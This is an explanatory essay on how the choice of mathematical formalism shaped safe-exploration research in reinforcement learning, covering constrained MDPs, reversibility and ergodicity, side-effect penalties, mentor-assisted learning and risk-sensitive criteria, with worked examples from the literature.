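# How the choice of formalism steers safety research, with safe exploration as the main case

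## Safe exploration and the ways a formalism can steer a field

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and observing the results. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the agent do this without causing unacceptable harm while it learns. Researchers have proposed several formalisms for this problem, each a mathematical statement of the objects involved, the objective, and what counts as a solution. Some defined safety as the ability to undo mistakes, others as aversion to bad outcomes, and others as a limit on expected cost. In 2019, researchers introduced a benchmark called Safety Gym and proposed the limit on cost as the standard formalism. If the choice of formalism shapes what a field studies, this choice may also have determined which kinds of harm safety researchers examined and which they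 missed.

### Learning by trial and error

At each step the agent is in some state, such as the position and speed of a robot helicopter, and picks an action, such as a change of rotor speed. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability, is a policy. The usual model of all this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

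$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. This objective has no separate term for harm, so a crash matters only through the reward the designer assigns to it. A policy with a good average return may still crash occasionally.

Training is usually divided into episodes, in which the agent acts for a number of steps and then restarts from an initial state. A simulated helicopter that crashes, for example, is back in the air at the start of the next episode. Most benchmarks in the field have this structure, explicitly or implicitly, according to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

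Since the agent does not know beforehand which actions bring reward, it must sometimes try actions that look worse on current evidence. A common rule, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best known action otherwise. Another, R-max, treats unexplored parts of the environment as if they held the highest possible reward. Neither tries to avoid danger, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, pointed out; a more coherent strategy could do even more damage, because it would follow a bad plan consistently. In an Atari game, the agent loses some points. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) estimated that a standard deep reinforcement learning agent of the time made on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, during training.

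An agent that relies on random exploration also faces a logical difficulty, because it must visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. García and Fernández (2015) concluded in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can rule out such visits in high-risk environments without some knowledge from outside the agent's own experience.

### Harm during training and harm afterwards

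García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" joins two different problems. A robot that trains in a simulator can crash ten thousand times there and still reach the factory floor with a policy that never crashes. If it learns on the factory floor instead, every crash during training has real consequences.

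The difference is easy to write down. Let $\pi_n$ be the policy that the agent uses in episode $n$ of $N$, let $J_c(\pi)$ be the expected total of some recorded cost under policy $\pi$, and let $d$ be the amount that the designer accepts. A safe finished policy requires only

$$J_c(\pi_N)\le d,$$

whereas safe exploration requires

$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d \quad\text{for every } n=1,\dots,N.$$

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the crux of the subject is that an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must be safe in every episode. But their inequality limits only an expected total, so an agent can do harm on some runs and still satisfy it if the average stays under $d$.

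### Four choices inside a formalism

That last point is an example of one of the four choices that a formalism requires and everyday talk of "safety" leaves open.

One choice is what to record as harm. It could be a visit to a state on a list of unsafe states, a large negative reward, or the loss of any way back to where the agent started. An omitted failure mode is one that the formalism, as people normally use it, neither records nor penalises. García and Fernández reproduce a small example from earlier work by Geibel and Wysotzki. An agent on a grid earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and some squares are error states, which end the episode without any explicit penalty. If the designer measures risk by the variance of the return, a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher risk than one that heads for the goal. Judging policies by their worst outcome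 does not help either, since every policy on this grid has the same worst outcome.

The next choice is how to add up harm, which can be done over time, over runs, or by the worst case. In an example that García and Fernández take from Heger, one policy has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44+2\gamma$, while another yields $310+2\gamma$ in both. The first policy is better by 1 on average but worse by 266 in the worst case. Even researchers who agree on using constraints formulate them differently. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven common versions, which limit, among other things, the expected total cost over an episode, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or, with certainty, the cost at each step.

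Formalisms also differ in who must supply the specification and how much they must supply. A designer may have to list the unsafe states and choose a threshold, or a human teacher may have to watch and step in. A variance criterion needs little beyond the reward and a weight for risk. The choice determines who is to blame when the specification is wrong, and how much the method can do in a setting that nobody has described in advance.

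The remaining choice is what counts as progress, which may be a better final policy, less harm during learning, or a proof that some limit holds. The 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which included a helicopter control task, scored performance after the learning phase, so reducing crashes during learning helped an entrant only indirectly.

### How such choices could steer research

The classic account of how shared commitments direct a field is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn described ordinary research as puzzle-solving under a paradigm, which scientists absorb mainly from standard worked examples in textbooks and laboratory exercises. The paradigm gives them a criterion for choosing problems that can be assumed to have solutions. Rules also limit which solutions are acceptable, just as a child can make a picture out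 of jigsaw pieces without solving the jigsaw. Kuhn warned that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems "because they cannot be stated in terms of the conceptual and instrumental tools" it provides.

But Kuhn did not think the narrowing was foolish. When eighteenth-century astronomers failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances. Others kept the law, and in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply it successfully. A field that keeps the same formalism may be making good progress.

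In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) describes more mundane pressures on what scientists study. In 1983 the US National Institutes of Health funded 54 projects on oncogenes, the cancer genes that certain normal genes can turn into. By 1987 it funded 648. Fujimura attributed this growth to a package of theory and standardised laboratory techniques that let scientists construct "doable" problems. A problem was doable if scientists could investigate it with existing techniques, their laboratories had the resources or could easily import them, and the results would satisfy an audience that mattered, such as funders. Such problems suited graduate students, who needed theses, and assistant professors, who needed preliminary data. In Fujimura's account, by 1984 researchers were taking up oncogene research primarily because others had.

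These ideas suggest four ways a formalism could affect what people work on in reinforcement learning. The most obvious is that it makes some problems solvable. Exponential utility scores a policy by averaging an exponential function of its return. García and Fernández describe it as the most popular and best analysed approach to risk-sensitive control, but say that much less work on it followed in reinforcement learning because it fitted badly with methods such as Q-learning, which learn from experienced rewards without building a model of the environment. Limits on expected total cost, by contrast, became popular. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that cost adds up exactly as reward does, so researchers can combine the two into one weighted sum and reuse existing theory.

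A formalism also sets default assumptions. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a great many papers open with "Consider a Markov decision process defined by the tuple". They list four habits that reinforce each other, making it hard to replace one while keeping the rest: the MDP itself, the search for a finished optimal policy, expected total reward as the measure, and episodic benchmarks. Separating training from testing belongs to the same set of habits, and it makes it easy to treat harm during training as outside the evaluation. Bowling and Elelimy are writing about agents that never stop learning, not about safety, and they support their claims with argument rather than measurement.

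The choices researchers make when turning a formalism into code can also affect results. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) examines the Atari games on which much of the field tests its algorithms. Losing one life ends the episode by default in the software libraries CleanRL and StableBaselines3, but not in Dopamine and Gymnasium, and this setting can change an agent's measured performance considerably. Castro's evidence also complicates the claim that formalisms steer research. The Atari suite as researchers run it does not match the simple MDP in their papers, because the agent receives processed screen images rather than the full state. An effect of the benchmark is therefore not necessarily an effect of the formalism behind it.

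Finally, reviewers can more easily judge a paper that reports a lower number on a familiar measure than one that redefines harm. Yet the familiar number may be fragile. Castro shows that the ranking of two well-known algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, can change dramatically with the subset of games. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that the success of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest drew researchers to the method. They argue that it also encouraged researchers to judge all methods in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best. If they are right, a successful approach can lead a field to adopt tests that favour it. The size of such effects would need to be measured.

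### The field in 2015

A formalism can only steer a field away from alternatives that exist, and in 2015 there were many. García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change the optimality criterion, meaning what the agent maximises, and methods that keep the criterion but change how the agent explores. They sorted the criteria into four families.

| Family | What the designer asks for | Difficulty that García and Fernández report |
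|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The policy with the best worst outcome | Overly pessimistic, since very rare events decide the choice |
| Risk-sensitive | High expected return with an allowance for risk, such as variance or the probability of reaching an error state | A policy with low variance can still be dangerous |
| Constrained | The highest expected return among policies that respect set limits | Thresholds are hard to choose and many of the problems are computationally intractable |
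| Other | A measure from finance, such as value at risk, the loss that a policy exceeds only with a set small probability | One such method had proved effective only in an MDP with 14 states |

Most methods that change how an agent explores use outside knowledge. Some give the agent prior information at the start, some derive a policy from a teacher's demonstrations, and some let a teacher advise the agent as it learns. A smaller group uses a measure of risk to choose which actions to try.

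The survey compares thirty individual methods. Twenty change the exploration process and ten change the criterion, and only four of those ten use constraints. Those four constrain different things. One requires a minimum expected return, another limits variance, Moldovan and Abbeel's requires that the agent can probably return to its starting state, and a tax-collection system for New York State observes legal, business and resource limits. Reversibility was then one of several kinds of constraint and had not yet become a competing approach.

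García and Fernández also noted that most methods that change the criterion aimed for a safe final policy, with little attention to safety during learning. Most work on exploration in the strict sense was in the other branch, which used teachers and demonstrations. Because the risks varied, methods had different safety objectives and produced different "safe" policies, which made it difficult to draw up a common benchmark. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called safe exploration arguably the most studied problem on its list and proposed a broad suite of environments with conceptually distinct pitfalls, both physical and abstract. As late as 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* urged researchers in the area to pin down what they were trying to achieve. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues described the constrained criterion as a prevalent approach.

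### What would show that the formalism mattered

The steering claim is that if the field had settled on a different formalism, a similar number of researchers with similar skill and funding would have studied noticeably different failures. A correlation between the use of constrained MDPs and the publication of papers about them does not establish this counterfactual.

The claim that a formalism steered research away from a failure can be true only if that failure was tractable under some formalism available at the time. If it was equally hard under all of them, difficulty explains the neglect. The mix of topics should also shift after the formalism takes hold. If researchers had already moved to a topic and the formalism only gave their work a name, the topic's popularity came first. The pattern of neglect is more telling than either of these tests. A general shortage of interest or money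 would reduce work on every kind of harm, while steering should leave gaps where the formalism has no variable for the harm or the benchmark gives no credit for preventing it. There should also be evidence of the mechanism, such as researchers who choose a problem because an algorithm or a test for it exists.

Difficulty and formalism are hard to separate, though. Fujimura's doable problems are doable partly because somebody has standardised the tools, and the constrained approach spread even though the survey described many constrained problems as intractable in 2015. Deep learning is another possible explanation. Its rise favoured methods that scale to large neural networks, and could have produced both the preference for one formalism and the change in topics, without either causing the other.

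These explanations are hardest to tell apart in the case of reversibility. García and Fernández note that a method based on reversibility needs a model of the environment, given or learned, because an agent cannot otherwise work out whether it will be able to return to an earlier state. If research on irreversible harm later declined, that could be because the standard formalism did not include such harm, or because learning a good enough model was too hard.

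## Reversibility and ergodicity: an assumption that became a definition of safety

Theorists first assumed reversibility in reinforcement learning to prove that an agent exploring an unknown environment would come close to the best possible reward in a reasonable number of steps. Such guarantees are much easier to prove if the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) pointed out that most physical systems are not ergodic, and defined safety as the ability to return.

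### How exploration proofs treated mistakes

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced R-max, an exploration rule that makes the agent optimistic about whatever it has not explored, and so sends it there. The agent then either earns a high reward or collects data that correct its model. They proved that the agent's average reward comes close to that of the best policy, and that the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

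The proof works despite mistakes during learning because the score is a long-run average. Suppose that learning takes $m$ steps and that each loses at most $R_{\max}$. Over $T$ steps the average loss is at most $mR_{\max}/T$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows. But this holds only if the agent can still reach the rewarding states once it has learned. If it goes over a cliff on its tenth step, it keeps losing reward on every later step, and the average loss does not approach zero.

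In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) wrote that a learner judged by its average reward can recover from its "youthful mistakes". They stated their main theorem for environments in which each policy's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts, and said they did this to keep the exposition simple.

Moldovan and Abbeel later complained that authors present ergodicity as a "harmless technical assumption" although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. That is a little unfair to these two papers, since both discuss what happens without the assumption, but they respond by weakening the goal. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of a policy as its value from the worst starting state. They argue that a learner without prior knowledge cannot guess which action avoids disaster, so nobody should expect it to, and they add that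 their results are "primarily interesting" where every state is reachable. Kearns and Singh offer a similar fix, and also a weaker goal, which is to do nearly as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up. By any of these standards, an agent that falls off a cliff and then acts as well as it can from the bottom has succeeded. Fatal mistakes were thus an omitted failure mode, because the theory could describe them but its measure of success did not penalise them.

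### The chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent does not know its environment exactly. It has a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the MDPs that it might be in. It starts from a home state $s_0$ and explores with an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At some random time $T$, the recall time, the experiment ends, perhaps because a robot helicopter is running out of fuel. The chance of a recall at each step is $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.999$ it comes after about 1,000 steps on average. The agent is then in some state $S_T$ and switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. Let $h_M(s)$ be the probability that the return policy ever gets it home from state $s$ if the true environment is $M$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

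$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\beta}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[h_M(S_T)\,\big|\,M,\pi_o\big]\Big]\ge\delta .$$

The inner expectation averages the chance of getting home over the states the agent may be in when it is recalled, and the outer one averages the result over the environments the agent considers possible. A safety level $\delta$ of 0.98 therefore allows a 2% chance of no return. A level of 1 is usually impossible, because almost any real system has some small chance of breaking. In an ergodic environment every policy satisfies the condition at every level, so earlier theorists did not need it.

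Safety is a property of policies, so labelling each state or action as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones does not generally define it. Moldovan and Abbeel constructed a small counterexample to each of three simpler definitions of safety, including this one. In the counterexample to labelling, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other keeps repeating an action until the agent lands, with certainty, in a state that has no exit. No label on the shared state is right for both policies, because the danger depends on how often the agent takes the risk. Similarly, if a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing at each crossing, an agent that crosses it twice survives with probability $0.95^2\approx0.90$, but one that crosses it fifty times survives with probability of about 0.08. A list of forbidden states is enough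 only where a single visit to a state is already the harm.

The definition requires a single return policy for the whole belief, not just a way back in each environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the way back runs through an upper state in one environment and a lower state in another, and the agent thinks both environments equally likely. The agent knows that a route exists, but not which one to take.

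Another shortcut is to merge the possible environments into one average environment. Suppose a door on the way home is either unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average environment, each push opens the door with probability one half, so an agent that pushes ten times will almost always get through. In reality, the agent's chance of getting through is one half, however many times it pushes.

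### A hard problem and a stricter substitute

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. Their proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into the problem of getting an agent home. 3SAT gives a list of clauses with three true-or-false terms each, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one term true in every clause. In the translation, the agent does not know the truth values and can leave a state only if the matching term is true. A way home is possible exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast test for safe policies would also solve 3SAT quickly.

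To get around this, they imposed a stricter condition that a computer can check. They did use the average environment, but subtracted a correction for every action whose result is uncertain:

$$\sigma^{\beta}_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}E_\beta\!\left[\min\left(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-E_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\right)\right].$$

The correction is zero if the agent knows where the action leads and negative otherwise. The corrected calculation never overstates the chance of getting home, but it may understate it badly. For the door, each push has a correction of −0.5 and the calculated chance of getting through is 0, although the true chance is 0.5.

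The algorithm then works in two steps. It first finds the policy that gives the best chance of getting home and records a lower bound on this chance, $v_s$, for each state $s$. It then looks for the best exploration policy that satisfies

$$E\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left((1-\gamma)\,v_{S_t}+\gamma\,\sigma^{\beta}_{S_t,A_t}\right)\ge\delta .$$

This second problem is a constrained MDP, the formalism that Safety Gym later proposed as the standard. Researchers who adopted that standard could therefore still express irreversibility, but they would have needed a constraint that tracks whether the agent can still return to its starting state. To compute that constraint, they would have needed a model of the environment and the solution to another MDP.

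Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using satellite height data for a 2 km by 1 km area divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and not get out. Each explorer had 15,000 steps, and its score was how much it reduced uncertainty about the heights on the map, measured as entropy.

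| Safety level | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that used the average environment without the correction did just as badly, even at level 0.98, as the example of the door suggests. Safety helped exploration here, although a looser level helped more than a strict one. The experiment covers one area, and the only harm is getting stuck, which also ends exploration. If the rover could have damaged something and driven on, avoiding that damage would not have helped it explore in the same way.

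### Safe steps and a way back

A real rover can also tip over or break a wheel. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore requires every step to meet a safety limit, in addition to requiring that the agent can return. In its algorithm, SafeMDP, the agent is told where each move leads but not how safe each state is. Safety is a number, such as one based on the steepness of the ground, that must stay above a threshold. The agent starts in a small area known to be safe and takes measurements. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at nearby points with a margin of error, extends these measurements to unvisited states. The agent may enter a state only if even the pessimistic prediction of its safety is above the threshold and the agent can get there and back through safe states. Turchetta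 and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent stays above the threshold and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy.

In their experiment, the rover explored 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain with a hill that it could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. Each run lasted 525 iterations or until the rover attempted an unsafe action. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. Turchetta and colleagues compared it with four other methods:

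- A version that did not favour measurements likely to enlarge the safe area stayed safe but explored only a small part of it.
- A rover that respected the limit on steepness but ignored the way back soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target.
- A rover without the limit on steepness crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe slope. It did take the way back into account, but its model told it that it could return from anywhere.
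- A rover that moved at random attempted an unsafe action after some exploration.

Turchetta and colleagues concluded that neither ergodicity nor safe states are enough on their own. Their evidence against ergodicity alone depends on how they built the model. SafeMDP's map of possible moves treats Mars as flat and accounts for slopes only through the safety threshold, so without the threshold, requiring a way back rules out nothing. Moldovan and Abbeel had included the slopes in their map of possible moves, and there requiring a way back was enough to keep the rover out of the craters. The failure of the rover that ignored whether it could return is more informative, because an agent can take only safe steps and still reach a state with no safe next step.

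The practical version of SafeMDP also limits risk per iteration rather than over the whole run, an assumption that Turchetta and colleagues say Moldovan and Abbeel share. Small risks can therefore add up over a long mission.

The same three researchers extended the idea in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019). Their method checks the suggestions of any existing exploration algorithm and investigates only the states relevant to those suggestions. The agent must still be able to return, but the designer's main input is now a safety function with a threshold. By 2019, the year Safety Gym appeared, reversibility had become one part of a constrained problem in this line of work.

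### Ergodic rewards

Researchers also apply the word "ergodic" to rewards, where it means something else. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a stream of rewards ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over time for a single agent:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_t^{(j)}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}r_k^{(i)} .$$

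Here $r_t^{(j)}$ is the reward of agent $j$ at step $t$, and the equation must hold with probability 1 for every agent $i$ and every step.

Their main example is a game of coin tosses. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails takes away 40%, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four results are losses. Over a long game a typical player sees about as many heads as tails, and each pair multiplies wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, a loss of about 5% a round. After 1,000 rounds the typical player has about $10^{-21}$, while the mean is about $10^{23}$ because a tiny share of players have enormous fortunes.

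In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, on a version of this game in which the agent could choose what fraction of its wealth to stake. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. Median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they trained PPO again with the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward, the median rose to 5,645. The results differ because staking everything maximises expected wealth, while staking a quarter maximises its expected logarithm.

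PPO worked correctly in the first run, optimizing expected return as reinforcement learning normally does. The resulting policy ruined the median player, but its mean over a million runs was about 48,000, higher than the cautious policy's mean of 15,883 over 100 runs.

Fatal states usually break ergodicity in both senses. If a robot can be destroyed, some states are unreachable afterwards, and its rewards usually stop being ergodic too, because surviving robots keep collecting rewards while destroyed ones do not. But neither property guarantees the other. In the coin game, a run of heads can win back any loss, yet the two averages diverge. Conversely, an agent that receives the same reward in every state has ergodic rewards no matter how much it breaks, so making rewards ergodic does not guarantee that mistakes are reversible.

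### Learning to undo

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needed an explicit model and worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, applied the idea to neural networks and simulated robots. They trained one policy to do the task and another to restore the starting position, partly because somebody otherwise has to put a real robot back in place after each attempt. Before the agent takes an action, it checks the action's estimated value for the reset policy, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If the value is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. When the reset policy earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, this value is the estimated probability of getting back, so the threshold resembles $\delta$.

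In a small grid, Eysenbach and colleagues reduced manual resets by 78% by raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4, and the agent took no longer to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, their method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. But the method loses the formal guarantee, because the agent has to learn the probability of getting back from experience and can miss a dangerous state early in training.

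Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested agents of this kind on tasks where some mistakes really are irreversible, in *REVERSAL-BENCH*. In one task, a robot arm moves objects on a table. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs in which the object ended up out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then put a shelf below the edge to catch the object within the arm's reach. The object left the table just as often, but no run ended with it out of reach. The difference is therefore due to irreversibility, not task difficulty.

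In a navigation task with a trap, agents with learned reset policies and agents trained with constrained methods got caught more often as the trap grew. One agent that planned with a learned model eventually found a way past the trap, but it had fallen in while exploring. If every step carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$ of getting trapped, the chance of still being free after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. Agents trained in ordinary episodes were never permanently trapped, because the simulator reset the environment at regular intervals.

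Grinsztajn and colleagues tried to recognise irreversible actions without attempting to undo them. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), their method trains a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. A vase often goes from whole to broken but never back, so the order of events helps show that breaking it is irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for looking only at a fixed window of time, which misses longer ways back, and for using the same threshold in every situation. Shaik and Venkataraman add that an object lying out of reach on the floor looks the same whether time runs forwards or backwards. The classifier cannot tell this permanent failure from an object harmlessly at rest.

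### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in AI safety also applied reversibility to the agent's surroundings. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $b_t$, such as the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. The agent pays for every state that has become harder to reach:

$$d(s_t;b_t)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\left(R(b_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\right),$$

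where $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. Under a simple requirement to be able to return, an agent that has broken one vase has nothing more to lose by breaking nine others. Relative reachability makes each further loss count. The choice of baseline matters as well. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from making irreversible changes, such as eating their lunch. A baseline of inaction removes that reason.

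Turner and colleagues suggested attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals, even goals picked at random. In 2019, the same year as Safety Gym, Wainwright and Eckersley released SafeLife, a benchmark for such methods. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to simple rules, and its side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs patterns unrelated to its task. Turner and colleagues later reported that their penalty reduced side effects in SafeLife. These methods penalise irreversible changes but do not forbid them, so the agent can still make one when the task reward outweighs the penalty.

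### Learning theory without second chances

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all learning theory still assumes that an agent can recover from any error. They explain why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven), another leads to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent can't tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without some further assumption. One alternative is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state on, as Kearns and Singh did for discounted rewards. But then an agent in Hell counts as optimal, since all its actions are equally good.

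Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help, and the mentor shows what they would do in the current state. The researchers also assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. The result holds for irreversible environments with infinitely many states, while earlier guarantees by Maillard and by Kosoy covered only finite ones. This result fits García and Fernández's conclusion that an agent cannot avoid disaster without some outside knowledge.

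An earlier result, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), shows how much depends on the way risk is added up. Previous bounds implied that the average chance of catastrophe per step goes to zero. That guarantee is weak because the expected number of catastrophes can still grow without limit, as it does when the chance at step $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$. The 2024 paper shows that the total chance goes to zero.

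These guarantees may be slow to take effect. In Plaut and colleagues' bound, the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step requires about four million times as many steps.

### Temporary harm and useful irreversible acts

The $\delta$-safe condition concerns only whether the agent can get back to where it started. A robot that cuts off a hospital's power for an hour and then restores it can satisfy the condition. If a patient dies, that can count as a violation, provided the state description includes patients. But an hour of pain from which the patient recovers does not count.

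The condition also doesn't distinguish good irreversible acts from bad ones, a weakness that Safety Gym's designers raised too. Surgery, cooking and posting a letter cannot be undone. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' grids, reaching either of two goals completes the task, but the agent cannot leave one of them. The reset policy kept the agent away from that goal, which did no harm because the other goal was just as good. If it had been the only goal, the reset policy would have prevented the agent from completing the task. Eysenbach and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the agent can return from at least one of the states with the highest reward.

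A designer can permit useful irreversible acts by leaving their effects out of the description of the home state, so that a posted letter, for example, does not count as a change. The designer has to leave something out, because no agent can recover the fuel it has burned or the time it has spent. For Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, home was a place on the map. The designer still has to decide which changes the agent must be able to undo, even though reversibility seems to remove the need to list harms.

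## Risk-sensitive control: safety as aversion to bad outcomes

Risk-sensitive control requires less of the designer than reversibility does, because the designer doesn't have to decide which changes the agent must be able to undo. The designer keeps the ordinary reward, but the agent maximises a risk measure instead of the expected total reward. A risk measure is a function that scores the whole distribution of returns and can give bad returns extra weight.

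Suppose an agent can choose between a sure reward of 95 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has a mean of 99, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent takes it. Whether a cautious agent should take it depends on the risk measure, and researchers have proposed several since the 1970s.

### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, considered a decision maker with constant risk sensitivity, whose attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much they have already earned. Such an agent maximises its certain equivalent, the sure amount that it would accept in place of the uncertain return $R$. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, write it as

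$$\rho_\beta(R)=-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right].$$

A positive coefficient $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse and a negative one makes it risk-seeking, though some authors use the opposite sign. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula gives the mean. With $\beta=0.05$ the gamble is worth about 82, so the agent takes the sure 95.

For small $\beta$, the formula is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

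$$\rho_\beta(R)\approx\mathbb{E}[R]-\frac\beta2\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The approximation can be poor when a disaster is rare and large. The gamble has a variance of 99, so the approximation gives about 96.5, and an agent that relied on it would take the gamble over the sure 95. García and Fernández also point out that penalising variance directly penalises unexpectedly good outcomes as much as bad ones. If the sure 95 came with a free 1% chance of another 100, the mean would rise to 96, but the variance would rise from 0 to 99 and the score would fall to 93.5, so the agent would refuse the extra chance. Under exponential utility, the extra chance raises the value to 95.2.

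The coefficient is hard to choose. In this example the agent's choice changes at a $\beta$ of about 0.028, a number with no obvious meaning. The right coefficient also depends on the unit of reward. If the designer counts reward in hundreds, so that the options pay 1 and 0.95, an agent with $\beta=0.05$ switches to the gamble. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, mention both difficulties and say that practitioners often prefer measures based on quantiles.

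In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) applied an exponential criterion to linear systems with quadratic costs. The resulting feedback rule depends on the covariance of the random disturbances, unlike the best rule for the ordinary version of the problem, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. Jacobson's rule is also equivalent to the solution of a game without randomness. This equivalence was an early link between risk aversion and robust control.

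### The worst case, and learning without a model

Under the worst-case criterion, the gamble is worth 0. In 1994 Heger adapted Q-learning to this criterion. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state and moves it towards every new result. In Heger's version, as García and Fernández describe it, the estimate can only fall:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow\min\Big(\hat Q(s_t,a_t),\; r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a)\Big).$$

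A single failure therefore permanently sets the value of the gamble to 0, however often it succeeds afterwards. Gaskett tested the method in 2003 on a simulated cliff with random disturbances and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Heger had also proposed a milder criterion, which ignores the worst returns if their probability is below a set level. With that level at 5%, an agent would ignore the 1% chance of getting nothing and take the gamble.

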